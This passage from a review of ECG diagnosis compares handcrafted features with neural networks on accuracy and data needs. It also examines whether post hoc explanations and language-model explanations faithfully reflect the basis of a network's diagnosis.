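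Ji and colleagues also report that a commercial ECG device detected only 24% of the blocked arteries, while their best model, which combined the random forest and the network, detected 77%. The device may have been set to raise fewer false alarms. But the random forest also used handcrafted features, and its AUROC was close to the network's, so the size of the difference suggests that conventional software loses accuracy through its diagnostic rules as well as its features.

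*Machine learning models enhance detection of arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy* is about an inherited disease of the right ventricle that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Boosted trees that used only ECG features had an AUROC of 0.884 (95% confidence interval 0.825 to 0.944). An earlier model that learned from the raw waveforms of the same cohort reached 0.87. But the trees' features included how often the patient had extra beats from the ventricles, which doctors usually count over a day or more of monitoring, so the trees may have had information that a ten-second recording doesn't contain.

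### Earlier results for rhythm, risk and age

*On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning for Diagnosis* (Zvuloni, Read and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison so far, with 2.3 million ECGs from the Brazilian telehealth network that Ribeiro and colleagues used. It compared a random forest, which used up to 557 computed features per patient, with a neural network based on Ribeiro and colleagues' design. A third model combined the two.

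The first task was to recognize six abnormalities of rhythm or conduction in 827 ECGs that three cardiologists had labelled. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, and the second column shows how many test ECGs had each abnormality alone.

| Abnormality | Test ECGs | Features | Network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree block | 20 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Right bundle-branch block | 28 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
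| Left bundle-branch block | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sinus bradycardia | 15 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 11 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Sinus tachycardia (a fast but otherwise normal rhythm) | 35 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Average | | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The averages are practically equal, and the differences in single rows are based on too few cases to mean much. The random forest's accuracy stopped improving at about 50 features for each abnormality, few enough for a person to check in an audit.

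The second task was to predict from an ECG without atrial fibrillation whether the patient would develop it within five years. On a test set of more than 200,000 ECGs, the model using handcrafted features had an AUROC of 0.86 and the network had 0.87. The first figure may overstate how well the ECG measurements predict on their own, because the features for this task also included the patient's age and other clinical information, while the network used only the ECG.

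The third task was to estimate the patient's age, and the network was much more accurate than the features. Its estimates accounted for 83% of the variation in age (an R² of 0.83), compared with 60% for the features, and its average error was 6.3 years instead of 10.6. Zvuloni and colleagues explain that researchers designed the standard ECG features to diagnose heart disease, not to show age. The result shows that the signal contains information that hundreds of handcrafted features miss, although clinicians don't need an ECG to find out a patient's age.

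Strodthoff and colleagues got a less even result on PTB-XL. They trained random forests on the measurements from each of the three programs in their dataset and compared them with a published convolutional network. The table shows the average AUROC for each group of labels, using the best of the three complete feature sets.

| Labels | Number of labels | Best feature set | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
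| All | 71 | 0.875 (Glasgow) | 0.925 |
| Diagnoses | 44 | 0.907 (Glasgow) | 0.937 |
| Diagnostic subgroups | 23 | 0.886 (Glasgow) | 0.929 |
| Broad diagnostic classes | 5 | 0.924 (12SL) | 0.928 |
| Form of the waves | 19 | 0.803 (Glasgow) | 0.896 |
| Rhythm | 12 | 0.964 (ECGDeli) | 0.957 |

Handcrafted features are as accurate as the network on five broad classes, but become less accurate than the network as the labels become more specific. The gap is largest for labels that describe the form of the waves, even though many handcrafted features measure that form. These measurements describe each wave with only a few numbers, while the network receives every sample of the signal and can respond to a notch or a slur that those numbers don't capture.

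Bickmann and colleagues found the opposite on the same collection. In classifying ECGs into the five broad classes, XGBoost with the Glasgow program's features had a balanced accuracy of 0.709, against 0.644 for the InceptionTime network. The team trained both models on the same 6,150 or so ECGs, the ones for which it had features.

### How much training data each approach needs

Handcrafted features should do relatively well when labelled ECGs are scarce, because a program that measures QRS width has the definition of a QRS complex built in, while a network has to learn it from examples. Zvuloni and colleagues tested this by retraining their models on smaller samples.

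For the six abnormalities, the features reached their best average accuracy with 100,000 recordings, while the network needed 500,000 to do about as well. For future atrial fibrillation, the features had an AUROC of 0.85 with 100,000 recordings, and the network needed about 700,000 to match that. The network might have kept improving with more than the 806,000 recordings available for training. For age, the network did better at every sample size.

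These curves may exaggerate how much data a network needs. The team chose each model's settings on the full training set and kept them for the smaller samples, where a smaller network might have worked better. The choice of network can matter a lot. When Harvey and colleagues cut the training set for low ejection fraction from 143,644 ECGs to 13,568, their convolutional network's AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.630, but a ResNet trained on a sample of about the same size still scored 0.855.

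They compared the ResNet with trees that used both standard measurements and 30 learned numbers from an autoencoder:

| Labelled training ECGs | Measurements and learned numbers | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 143,644 | 0.901 | 0.892 |
| 14,364 | 0.870 | 0.855 |
| 1,436 | 0.846 | 0.811 |
| 143 | 0.761 | 0.705 |

The trees' advantage grows as labels become scarcer, but handcrafted features account for only part of it, because the autoencoder had already learned from about a million ECGs without diagnostic labels. Foundation models also benefit from earlier training, and Al-Masud and colleagues found that they can need far fewer labels than a network trained from scratch. The comparison of 100,000 recordings with 500,000 in the Brazilian data therefore applies to networks trained from scratch. A direct test of handcrafted features against a good foundation model, with a few hundred labels each,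 would be more useful to someone studying a rare disease today.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement reflects how doctors define the condition. Cardiologists diagnose first-degree block from the PR interval and sinus tachycardia from the heart rate, so a table that contains these values almost gives the diagnosis. A network can do much better only by measuring them more accurately. Doctors diagnose a leaking valve from an echocardiogram instead, and its effects on the ECG may be spread over details that nobody has thought to measure.

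The accuracy of handcrafted features also depends on the program that measures them. For rhythm labels in PTB-XL, the AUROC was 0.964 with ECGDeli's features, 0.945 with the Glasgow program's and 0.870 with 12SL's. Handcrafted features were therefore 0.007 ahead of the network with ECGDeli but 0.087 behind it with 12SL. ECGDeli's beat-by-beat measurements probably help with irregular rhythms. When Strodthoff and colleagues restricted the programs to the features they had in common, the commercial programs, Glasgow and 12SL, generally did better than ECGDeli on everything except rhythm. The EchoNext study used an open-source package, so commercial measurements might have narrowed the gap it found.

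Handcrafted features look better when they are compared with a weak network. Bickmann and colleagues tuned XGBoost with an extensive search for the highest balanced accuracy, their main measure of success. They tried fewer settings for InceptionTime, and its results varied by more than 6% between runs on the same data, about as much as the gap between the two models. They reported the network's best model, so an unlucky run doesn't explain its lower score, but the unstable training suggests a better network was possible. In the comparison by Strodthoff and colleagues, a different network did marginally better than handcrafted features on the same five classes, with many more training ECGs.

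Leaving out ECGs that software can't measure also favors features. Suppose a feature-based model correctly classifies 90% of the ECGs it can measure, which are nine tenths of the total, and 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 86%. A network that correctly classifies 88% of all ECGs is more accurate overall, but would score lower on a test restricted to the measurable ones. Ji and colleagues removed 93 ECGs with a fast rhythm from the ventricles and 115 with missing or noisy leads, too few of their 11,309 to change the result much. Bickmann and colleagues left out more than half of theirs, though probably not because the program had failed to measure them. This would have hurt the network mainly by shrinking its training set. On all the available ECGs, InceptionTime's balanced accuracy was 0.664, although the test set was also different.

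Some of the published statistics understate the noise from small test sets. The 827 Brazilian test ECGs include about a dozen cases of atrial fibrillation, so detecting one more raises sensitivity by roughly 8 percentage points. Yet Zvuloni and colleagues report highly significant differences between the features, the network and the combined model. They scored each model on 1,000 random subsets of the test set, then applied a t-test as if each score were a new observation. Ji and colleagues used a similar procedure. Drawing 10,000 subsets would make the differences look even more significant, even though the patients would be the same. The wide confidence intervals of Ji and colleagues better reflect the uncertainty in results from 741 patients.

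Accuracy can also fall when a model is used on patients from elsewhere, even if its features are readable. *Automated detection of arrhythmias using a novel interpretable feature set* (2025) sorted ECGs into nine classes with XGBoost, after reducing 654 features to 159. The weighted average F1 was 0.81 in cross-validation, which tests the model on held-out parts of its own dataset, but 0.68 on an external dataset. Even for atrial fibrillation, one of its best classes, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Bickmann and colleagues had suggested that features might transfer better than raw signals because they are less sensitive to the recording device. To test this, researchers would have to run both kinds of model on data from the same new hospital and compare how much the accuracy of each falls.

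### Adding handcrafted features to a network

Zvuloni and colleagues added handcrafted features to a network and found almost no change in accuracy across three tasks. The combined model's average error in estimating age was 6.26 years, against 6.32 for the network alone, and it was slightly less accurate on the other two tasks by most measures. The researchers conclude that the network had already learned the information in the features.

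Beer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs that supports this explanation for atrial fibrillation. They forced a network to learn features that were statistically independent of the handcrafted ones, and the features it learned were poor at detecting the condition. Most of the information that helps a network recognize atrial fibrillation may therefore be information that cardiologists had already turned into formulas.

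The EchoNext team tried three ways of combining ECG-FM's features with seven values: age, sex, two heart rates, the PR interval, the QRS duration and the corrected QT. AUROC fell slightly each time, from 0.851 to between 0.847 and 0.849.

Combining learned and handcrafted features helped more when the network's input was only part of the recording. In the study by Harvey and colleagues, the 30 learned features alone had an AUROC of 0.820 for low ejection fraction, and adding standard measurements raised it to 0.901. The two results come from different test sets, which may explain part of the gain. But the autoencoder's input was a single representative beat, which contains no information about heart rate or its variation, and the standard measurements supplied some of that information.

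Adding handcrafted features may also help when the learned features come from a network trained for a different task. Zvuloni and colleagues report that an earlier model of theirs predicted future atrial fibrillation using features from a network trained to detect existing atrial fibrillation. These learned features alone gave an AUROC of 0.82, and adding handcrafted features raised it to 0.91, higher than any model in their later comparison. They attribute much of that success to the network's earlier training on over a million additional ECGs.

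Ji and colleagues had the most success with combining the outputs of two finished models. The random forest and the network often missed different patients. Among patients with acute coronary syndrome, those whom only the forest detected tended to have flattened or inverted T waves, while those whom only the network detected tended to have the tall, broad T waves of a very early heart attack. The combined model applies logistic regression to the two models' probabilities, using the weighted sum

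z = w₁p_forest + w₂p_network + b

Training sets the values of w₁, w₂ and b. In the more successful version, the forest stays fixed while the network continues to train, so training can focus on the patients the forest gets wrong. In the test patients, this version's AUROC was 0.878 for acute coronary syndrome and 0.961 for a blocked artery, compared with 0.870 and 0.939 for the better single model in each case.

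The second gain is uncertain. In the validation set of 740 patients, the same combined model scored 0.935 for a blocked artery, lower than the forest (0.943) or the network (0.945) alone. Each set contained only about 60 patients with a blocked artery, so whether combining the models helps or hurts may depend on which patients were included. Simpler ways of combining models also gave mixed results. A version that left both models unchanged matched the network for a blocked artery in the test set, while Bickmann and colleagues found that averaging their two models' predictions lowered balanced accuracy from 0.709 to 0.691.

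A combined model doesn't make the whole decision verifiable, even where it helps. If the model takes a weighted sum of two probabilities, a doctor could at least see when the forest's and the network's probabilities differ, and check the measurements behind the forest's probability. Ji and colleagues also tried joining the two lists of features inside one network, but this would hide such differences, and it brought no consistent gain in accuracy.

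### The tasks where a trade-off exists

There is no good evidence that handcrafted features reduce accuracy for common rhythm and conduction disorders, as long as the software measures individual beats and the recording is clean enough to measure. A developer who chose a neural network for these tasks would need a different justification, such as better performance on noisy recordings. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes could apply here if the classifier that uses the features is also interpretable.

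For detecting structural heart disease, handcrafted features score about 0.02 lower in AUROC than an ordinary network and 0.05 lower than a well-adapted foundation model. The gap may be much larger when the features are only a short list of standard measurements. Detailed descriptions of wave shape also lose a good deal of accuracy. For predicting future atrial fibrillation, handcrafted features seem to lose little accuracy, but this is less certain because the models using them had access to age and clinical history. For heart attacks in patients with chest pain, the existing test is too small to reveal a moderate difference in either direction.

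These figures probably understate the accuracy lost by using only verifiable features, because most of the tables also contain quantities that few doctors could check. The 166 features in the EchoNext study include spectral statistics, and the 654 in the arrhythmia study rely on Fourier and wavelet transforms. The classifiers were forests or boosted trees, which are harder to follow than a short rule or a weighted sum. Fitting a simple model to intervals and amplitudes alone and testing it on the same EchoNext patients as ECG-FM would give a fairer estimate.

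## Whether explanations added afterwards make learned features checkable

A hospital that chooses a neural network for its accuracy might try to recover the reasons for each result with a post hoc explanation. If the explanation correctly showed which parts of the ECG the network relied on, a doctor could check those parts, even though the learned features have no names. Researchers have tested whether several kinds of explanation describe the network correctly.

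### How software draws an attribution map

Most attribution maps use the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if one voltage in the recording changed slightly. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each point:

S(l,t) = |∂F/∂x(l,t)|

F is the score for a diagnosis, and x(l,t) is the voltage in lead *l* at time *t*. If raising one sample by 0.01 mV would raise the score by 0.02, the saliency at that point is 2 per mV. SmoothGrad, a variant, averages many saliency maps, each computed after adding a little random noise to the ECG.

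Saliency can miss a wave that has already had its full effect. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as an R wave grows to 1 mV, and then levels off. If the patient's R wave is 2 mV high, a small change makes no difference, so its saliency is zero. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, usually a flat line, and adding up the gradients as the baseline gradually turns into the patient's ECG:

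IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x(i) dα

Here *i* is one sample in one lead, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual ECG). In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the R wave's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, its full effect.

Bender, Beinecke and colleagues explain in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022) that these values add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's. As with ECG-IMN, an exact total doesn't prove that the method has divided it correctly. The method also assigns almost none of the total to a missing P wave.

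Grad-CAM takes the traces from a late convolutional layer of the network, weights each by the average gradient of the score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps only the positive values. It then stretches the result into a map the length of the ECG. If the layer has reduced a ten-second recording to 20 time points, each point on the map covers half a second, which is longer than a typical QT interval. Even so, *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024) reports that Grad-CAM is the most popular explanation method for ECG networks.

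Different explanation methods can highlight different parts of the same ECG. Jang and Jo (2026), in *ExECG*, applied six methods to one network for atrial fibrillation. Four highlighted the P-wave region, while integrated gradients and a variant of Grad-CAM highlighted other parts. Jang and Jo take this agreement among the four as a sign that the network relies on the P wave. But the four methods share much of their mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

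### Plausible maps and faithful maps

An attribution map is plausible if it highlights the parts of the ECG that a cardiologist would look at, and faithful if it highlights the parts that determine the network's score. If a network detects heart attacks from mains hum, a faithful map will look wrong to a cardiologist, which makes it far more useful than a plausible one.

Comparing a map with a textbook therefore tests only whether the map is plausible. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology. In 43% of those studies, the researchers did not validate their explanations, and in 37% they only compared them with the literature.

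### Four experiments on 90 networks

*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. GE's 12SL program reduced each ECG to a median beat. The test covered nine diagnoses: sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm), sinus bradycardia, sinus tachycardia, atrial fibrillation, first-degree block, left and right bundle-branch block, low QRS voltage and a thickened left ventricle.

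The team trained the same convolutional network ten times for each diagnosis, from different random starting weights, which gave 90 networks. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The team then applied 12 attribution methods to the networks, including saliency, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and versions of SHAP adapted to raw signals, and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

One experiment compared the maps that different explanation methods produced for the same network and ECG. Maps from closely related methods sometimes agreed, with a correlation as high as 0.96, but those from different mathematical families of methods hardly correlated. Arends and colleagues don't consider this disagreement an error, because the methods measure different things, but it means that the explanation a doctor sees depends on which method the manufacturer chose.

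Another experiment compared maps from networks that differed only in their random start. The average correlation between maps was 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. It was lowest for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with another gradient method, at 0.29, and highest for SmoothGrad, at 0.82. At a correlation of 0.5, one map accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other.

This inconsistency undermines attempts to learn about a disease from one network's maps, because retraining the network may change them. The maps could still be faithful, since two equally accurate networks may work differently, like the foundation models that Al-Masud and colleagues compared. The median beat also contains little information about heart rate, so the networks for sinus bradycardia and tachycardia probably relied on indirect signs, which could vary from one network to the next.

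The third experiment tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. Arends and colleagues replaced the weights of one atrial fibrillation network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. For all 12 methods, the correlation with the original map fell quickly during the first three steps, and for nine it ended near zero. For saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, some correlation remained even with every layer randomized, so part of each of their maps does not depend on training.

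In the last experiment, the team replaced the 1% of points with the highest attribution with noisy estimates from neighboring points, ran the network again, and repeated this until they had altered 30% of the ECG. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall sharply. The table shows the results for three well-known methods in the experiments that tested each method separately.

| Method | Correlation between networks | Correlation after randomizing all weights | AUROC after altering 30% of the ECG |
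|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.82 | Some remains | About 0.50 |
| Saliency | 0.41 to 0.65 | Some remains | About 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 to 0.65 | Near zero | 0.92 |

For most of the other methods, the AUROC fell to about 0.75. The popular Grad-CAM did worst, since altering the nearly one-third of the ECG where its maps were strongest barely affected the networks. However, the experiment may favor methods that pick scattered points. Noise at many separate points can distort every wave in the beat, while Grad-CAM tends to pick one continuous stretch, so noise added there leaves the other waves intact.

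Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are too unreliable for high-stakes uses such as healthcare unless researchers validate them for the particular task. The randomization result is the least certain because it comes from one network and one diagnosis.

### Networks that predict the height of a wave

Nobody knows which parts of the ECG a diagnostic network really uses, so a map meant to show them is hard to judge. Wagner and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict the height of the P, R or T wave in each lead, using the Glasgow program's measurements as the correct answers. A network that predicts the height of the P wave in lead V1 should rely mainly on that wave, so a faithful map should highlight it.

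They tested saliency, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, each on a small and a large network. To measure how well a map picked out the right lead, they calculated

s = A(target lead) / Σ A(all leads)

where A is the overall strength of the map in a lead. A value of 1 means that the whole map falls in the right lead. Saliency did best in the limb leads. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation did better on average in the chest leads, but their results varied more from one ECG to another. Low values in the limb leads are partly unavoidable, because software can calculate four of the six from the other two, so a network can get the same information from several places.

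The methods differed more in which part of the heartbeat they highlighted. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation often gave the R peak the most weight, even when the network was predicting the height of the P or T wave. The network should depend most on the wave it is measuring, although it might use the R peak to locate the other waves. Wagner and colleagues report that only saliency put the most weight near the right wave in all six experiments (three waves and two networks), and they chose it for the rest of their work. However, a caption in their paper describes all four methods as favoring the QRS complex.

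Saliency did well in Wagner and colleagues' wave-height test, which requires the strongest part of a trained network's map to be in the right place. It did poorly when Arends and colleagues randomized a network's weights, a test that requires none of the map to remain once the training is undone. These results are compatible because a map can peak in the right place and still contain a background pattern that any network would produce.

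This background probably comes from the shape of the ECG. Even random filters respond strongly to the steep QRS complex, so the gradients of an untrained network may be larger there too. Saliency also ignores the sign of each gradient, which can make unrelated maps look alike. Suppose two networks have gradients of 0, 0, 3, −3 and 0, 0, 2, 2 at the same four instants, the last two in the QRS complex. The correlation between their gradients is 0, but the correlation between the absolute values is 1.

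A doctor who sees a highlighted QRS complex on a saliency map can't tell how much of the highlighting reflects the diagnosis and how much would appear on any map of that ECG.

### Patterns across groups of patients

Saliency maps are more informative when averaged over many patients. For each diagnosis, Wagner and colleagues took the 100 ECGs that a network scored highest, aligned the beats and averaged the maps. For old heart attacks in the front wall of the heart, the networks relied almost entirely on the start of the QRS complex in leads V1 and V2. For those in the lower wall, they relied on the Q wave, mainly in leads II, III, aVF and aVL. Both patterns agree well with the criteria cardiologists use.

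Bender and colleagues found similar agreement when they applied integrated gradients to the network that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on Brazilian ECGs. A visible P wave counted against atrial fibrillation, as it should. The results were much the same in a Chinese and a German collection.

Average maps can also reveal problems with the labels. Wagner and colleagues sorted the maps for one kind of heart attack into two groups, one of which seemed to contain milder cases. They examined ten ECGs from women in that group and found that these ECGs would count as normal variants under modern standards.

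But a map shows only a location. For left bundle-branch block, the average maps highlighted the QRS complex in V1, and Wagner and colleagues could not tell from the maps whether the networks were using the width of the complex.

### Concept activation vectors

Researchers use a concept activation vector to test whether a network uses something that people can define, such as a QRS complex wider than 120 ms. They collect one set of ECGs with wide QRS complexes and a random set without them, and run both through the network as far as a chosen layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the learned features in that layer. The direction that best separates them is the concept activation vector, v.

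The researcher then calculates how the score for a diagnosis would change if the features moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of features the chosen layer computes from the ECG x, h is the rest of the network, and ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to those features. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), S is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so moving the features towards "wide QRS" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of ECGs with the diagnosis for which S is positive. A TCAV score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent effect.

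Wagner and colleagues repeated this with ten vectors for each of ten trained copies of a network, and counted only concepts that the linear classifier recognized with more than 70% accuracy. In both the small and the large network, a wide QRS complex consistently raised the score for left bundle-branch block and lowered the score for a normal ECG. Abnormal Q waves raised the scores for old heart attacks. A standard voltage criterion, the depth of the S wave in V1 plus the height of the R wave in V5, raised the score for a thickened left ventricle.

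The method can also find patterns that developers may not want. Both networks gave higher scores for a normal ECG when the trace had features typical of women. Wagner and colleagues think this is at least partly because more of the women in the dataset had normal ECGs.

These results connect learned features to quantities that anyone can measure. However, most ECGs with a wide QRS complex have other abnormalities, so the vector may represent the unusual shape of a bundle-branch block rather than QRS width. A researcher could reduce this problem by choosing comparison ECGs that match in other respects. The TCAV score also uses only the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect scores as high as one with a large effect.

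The choice of concept matters too. Jang and Jo found that the concept "atrial fibrillation" had a high score in a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation. This result is almost circular and doesn't show whether the network uses the missing P waves, the irregular rhythm or something else.

### Why evidence about a group doesn't settle one decision

Wagner and colleagues suggest that average maps and concept tests could help regulators decide whether to certify a model. This is reasonable because a certifier wants to know what a network usually does, but a doctor who doubts a particular diagnosis needs to know how the network reached it.

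An average of many maps can be clear even when each map is too noisy to read. Suppose each patient's map contains a common signal with a strength of 1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The noise hides the signal in any single map, but averaging 100 maps reduces the noise to 3/√100 = 0.3, and the signal stands out. The average shows a real pattern in the network, but each patient's own map is still unreliable. Averaging also can't remove an error that affects every map in the same way, such as too much weight on the QRS complex.

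Group results also hide exceptions. If a wide QRS complex raises the score for left bundle-branch block in 90 of 100 patients, a disputed case may be one of the other ten. The average maps also came from the ECGs with the highest scores, whereas doctors are more likely to question a borderline result. One can calculate S for a single patient, but it describes a small change to the network's internal numbers, not how much the patient's QRS duration contributed to the diagnosis.

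### Counterfactual ECGs

Arends and colleagues propose a scale for explanations that runs from level 0, where the network gives only a result, to level 5, where the explanation resembles an expert's. Attribution maps are at level 1. If a map highlights a T wave, the network may have responded to the wave's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval. A level 2 explanation shows how a change to the ECG would affect the result, and a level 3 explanation identifies the feature responsible.

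A counterfactual ECG, which is meant to reach level 2, is an altered version of the patient's ECG that the same network diagnoses differently. Jang and Jo used a generative network to alter an ECG until the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The altered version had weaker P waves and less regular beats, both signs of atrial fibrillation. It also had irregular wave shapes that the condition doesn't explain, so a doctor couldn't tell which changes had affected the network's prediction.

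Mozolewski and colleagues build their counterfactuals from real recordings. Their program uses SHAP to find the stretches that matter most to the network, selects typical ECGs from the other class, aligns their R peaks with the patient's and copies parts of them into the patient's ECG. The altered ECG received the intended diagnosis in 81.3% of cases. The rate was 98.9% for heart attacks but only 13.2% for thickened heart muscle. On average, the program changed 78% of the signal, so a doctor couldn't tell from the changes which wave mattered.

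A more limited change would be easier to interpret. If software could widen only the QRS complex, from 100 to 130 ms, a doctor could confirm the change with calipers and see how the network's score changed. This would resemble the audit in which a reader corrects one measurement and recomputes the output. But lengthening only one interval may produce an ECG that no heart would generate, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how it scores real patients' ECGs.

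### Clusters and colours

Another way to explain a network is to cluster the numbers it computes at each moment of an ECG. Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 clusters in *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*. Coloring the trace by cluster divides it into stretches that the network represents similarly. Many of the boundaries matched those of the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, although nobody had given the network these categories.

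To test how much the clusters capture, the team trained a random forest that received only the share of each ECG belonging to each cluster. Its AUROC for five broad classes was 0.77, close to the network's 0.79, and its predictions matched the network's 93% of the time. The clusters therefore preserve much of the information behind the network's decisions. However, 0.79 is low for this task, and a summary like this might lose more of the information a better network uses.

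In one ECG labelled normal, the network detected ST and T-wave changes. A clinical review found abnormal Q waves and flattened T waves, so the label was wrong. In another ECG, three extra beats stood out in a different color. These examples suggest that the clusters can direct a doctor to the right part of a trace. But "cluster 4" has no more meaning than any other learned feature until somebody works out what it represents.

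Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, changed the input instead. They trained two identical networks on pictures of single heartbeats to recognize a dangerously long QT interval. One network received ordinary black traces. The other received traces with the area under the QT interval colored according to the QT interval and heart rate, following a published risk chart. They then tested both networks on people with epilepsy in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

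At the first visit, the AUROC was 0.903 with color and 0.719 without. With color, seven of the eight explanation methods placed more of their attribution in the QT region, and all eight produced maps that changed less when the input was altered slightly. The stability of the saliency maps, for example, rose from 0.525 to 0.704, where 1 means no change.

The color network's maps also scored higher on faithfulness overall, but that network detected many more of the dangerous beats, and its maps scored well mainly when it had detected the beat. For the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the advantage disappeared, and for three methods it reversed. Grad-CAM's faithfulness was close to zero with or without color.

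As Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge, accuracy rose because the same chart determined both the colors and which beats counted as dangerous, so the colors contained the answer. The task where color helps most therefore doesn't need a neural network, since a program that looked up the QT interval and heart rate on the chart would have matched the labels exactly, and a doctor could check both numbers.

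### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences, such as "the QRS complex lasts 134 ms and V1 has a second upward deflection". These claims are easier to check than a heat map. A doctor can measure the QRS complex, and software can do the same for thousands of explanations.

Many of these models learn from texts that another language model wrote. In *MEETI*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the measurements of each beat and the existing report for a dataset of 784,680 ECGs, and asked it to write longer interpretations. The input included the diagnosis but not the ECG trace. In *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on such texts may learn to repeat the textbook description of a diagnosis whatever the ECG looks like.

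Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, tested whether the claims in written explanations match the trace. Their checking program splits each explanation into claims and writes code to test each claim on the recording. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most consistent results; the program confirmed every claim in about 15% to 16% of its explanations. Two smaller models designed for medical signals reached 25% to 30% on some tasks, but most other results were below 10%.

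The checker also makes mistakes, so these percentages need a comparison. When Xu and colleagues ran it on cardiologists' notes, it confirmed 83% of the claims and every claim in 67% of the notes. When they reversed claims, for example by changing "wide" to "narrow", it still confirmed every claim in 12% of the notes. Physicians reviewed a sample of the notes that had failed and traced 63% of the failures to the software that marks the waves, often in borderline cases such as a QRS of 121 ms, and 17% to errors in the cardiologists' notes.

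Long explanations are also less likely to pass, because every claim must be confirmed. If the checker confirms a true claim 83% of the time and its errors are independent, an explanation with ten true claims passes only 0.83¹⁰ = 16% of the time. The share of explanations with at least half of their claims confirmed may be a fairer measure. It was 94% for the cardiologists' notes and 70% to 80% for the models, so the models still do worse, but by much less than on the stricter measure.

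In one of the serious errors, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but supported the diagnosis with deep Q waves that were not in the recording. Across the models and tasks, the accuracy of the diagnoses correlated only weakly (0.18) with the accuracy of the claims about the trace, so a correct diagnosis is little reason to trust the measurements that accompany it.

Oh and colleagues tested the steps separately in 19 models, using more than 6,400 ECGs covering 17 diagnoses. For each finding that a diagnosis required, a model had to select the right criterion, determine whether the ECG met it, and then identify the lead, the part of the trace or the range of the measurement. The best model answered the whole series correctly for about 7% of the ECGs, or 11% under more lenient scoring.

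These figures are low partly because each series has many questions. A model that answered each question correctly 80% of the time would get 12 in a row right only 7% of the time. The kind of error is more informative. Most models could name the right criterion but had trouble finding it on the trace, even though Oh and colleagues had left out noisy and borderline ECGs.

*ECG-R1* (2026) describes a model designed to base its reports on measurements and a diagnostic protocol. One version gave the right initial diagnosis for 86% of the ECGs from PTB-XL, more than any other model Oh and colleagues tested, but completed only 6% of the series. Its developers warn that its reports may still contain errors and misleading statements. Both tests date from March 2026, and stronger models have come out since, the best of which may make fewer of these mistakes.

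The models did much better when they did not have to read the trace. Hulu-Med, a medical model, diagnosed 57% of the PTB-XL cases correctly from the ECG alone, not far above chance for yes-or-no questions, and 99% after Oh and colleagues gave it the correct findings. This favors a separate feature stage, in which measurement software supplies the values and the language model only interprets them. *CARE-ECG* (2026) describes a related design that estimates physiological factors from the signal, retrieves medical literature to support the explanation and then checks whether the explanation is faithful.

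The measurements in an explanation may all be correct without being the reason for the diagnosis. A language model could recognize a bundle-branch block from the general appearance of the ECG and then copy the QRS duration from a table. A doctor who measured the QRS complex would confirm the stated duration but learn nothing about how the model reached its diagnosis. A developer could test whether the model relied on the duration by giving it a different value and checking whether the diagnosis changes along with the explanation.

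## Whether clinicians decide better when they can see the basis

Even a correct explanation protects patients only if it changes what doctors do. Advocates of verifiable features assume that doctors will catch more of the software's errors if they can see the basis for its diagnosis. Researchers know a fair amount about how doctors respond to wrong ECG diagnoses, but much less about whether showing doctors the reasons changes that response.

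### How far readers follow a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output despite evidence against it. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues looked for it in 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties at a Czech hospital. Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, weeks apart: once with no suggested diagnosis, once with one suggestion and once with four. The researchers deliberately made half of the single suggestions wrong.

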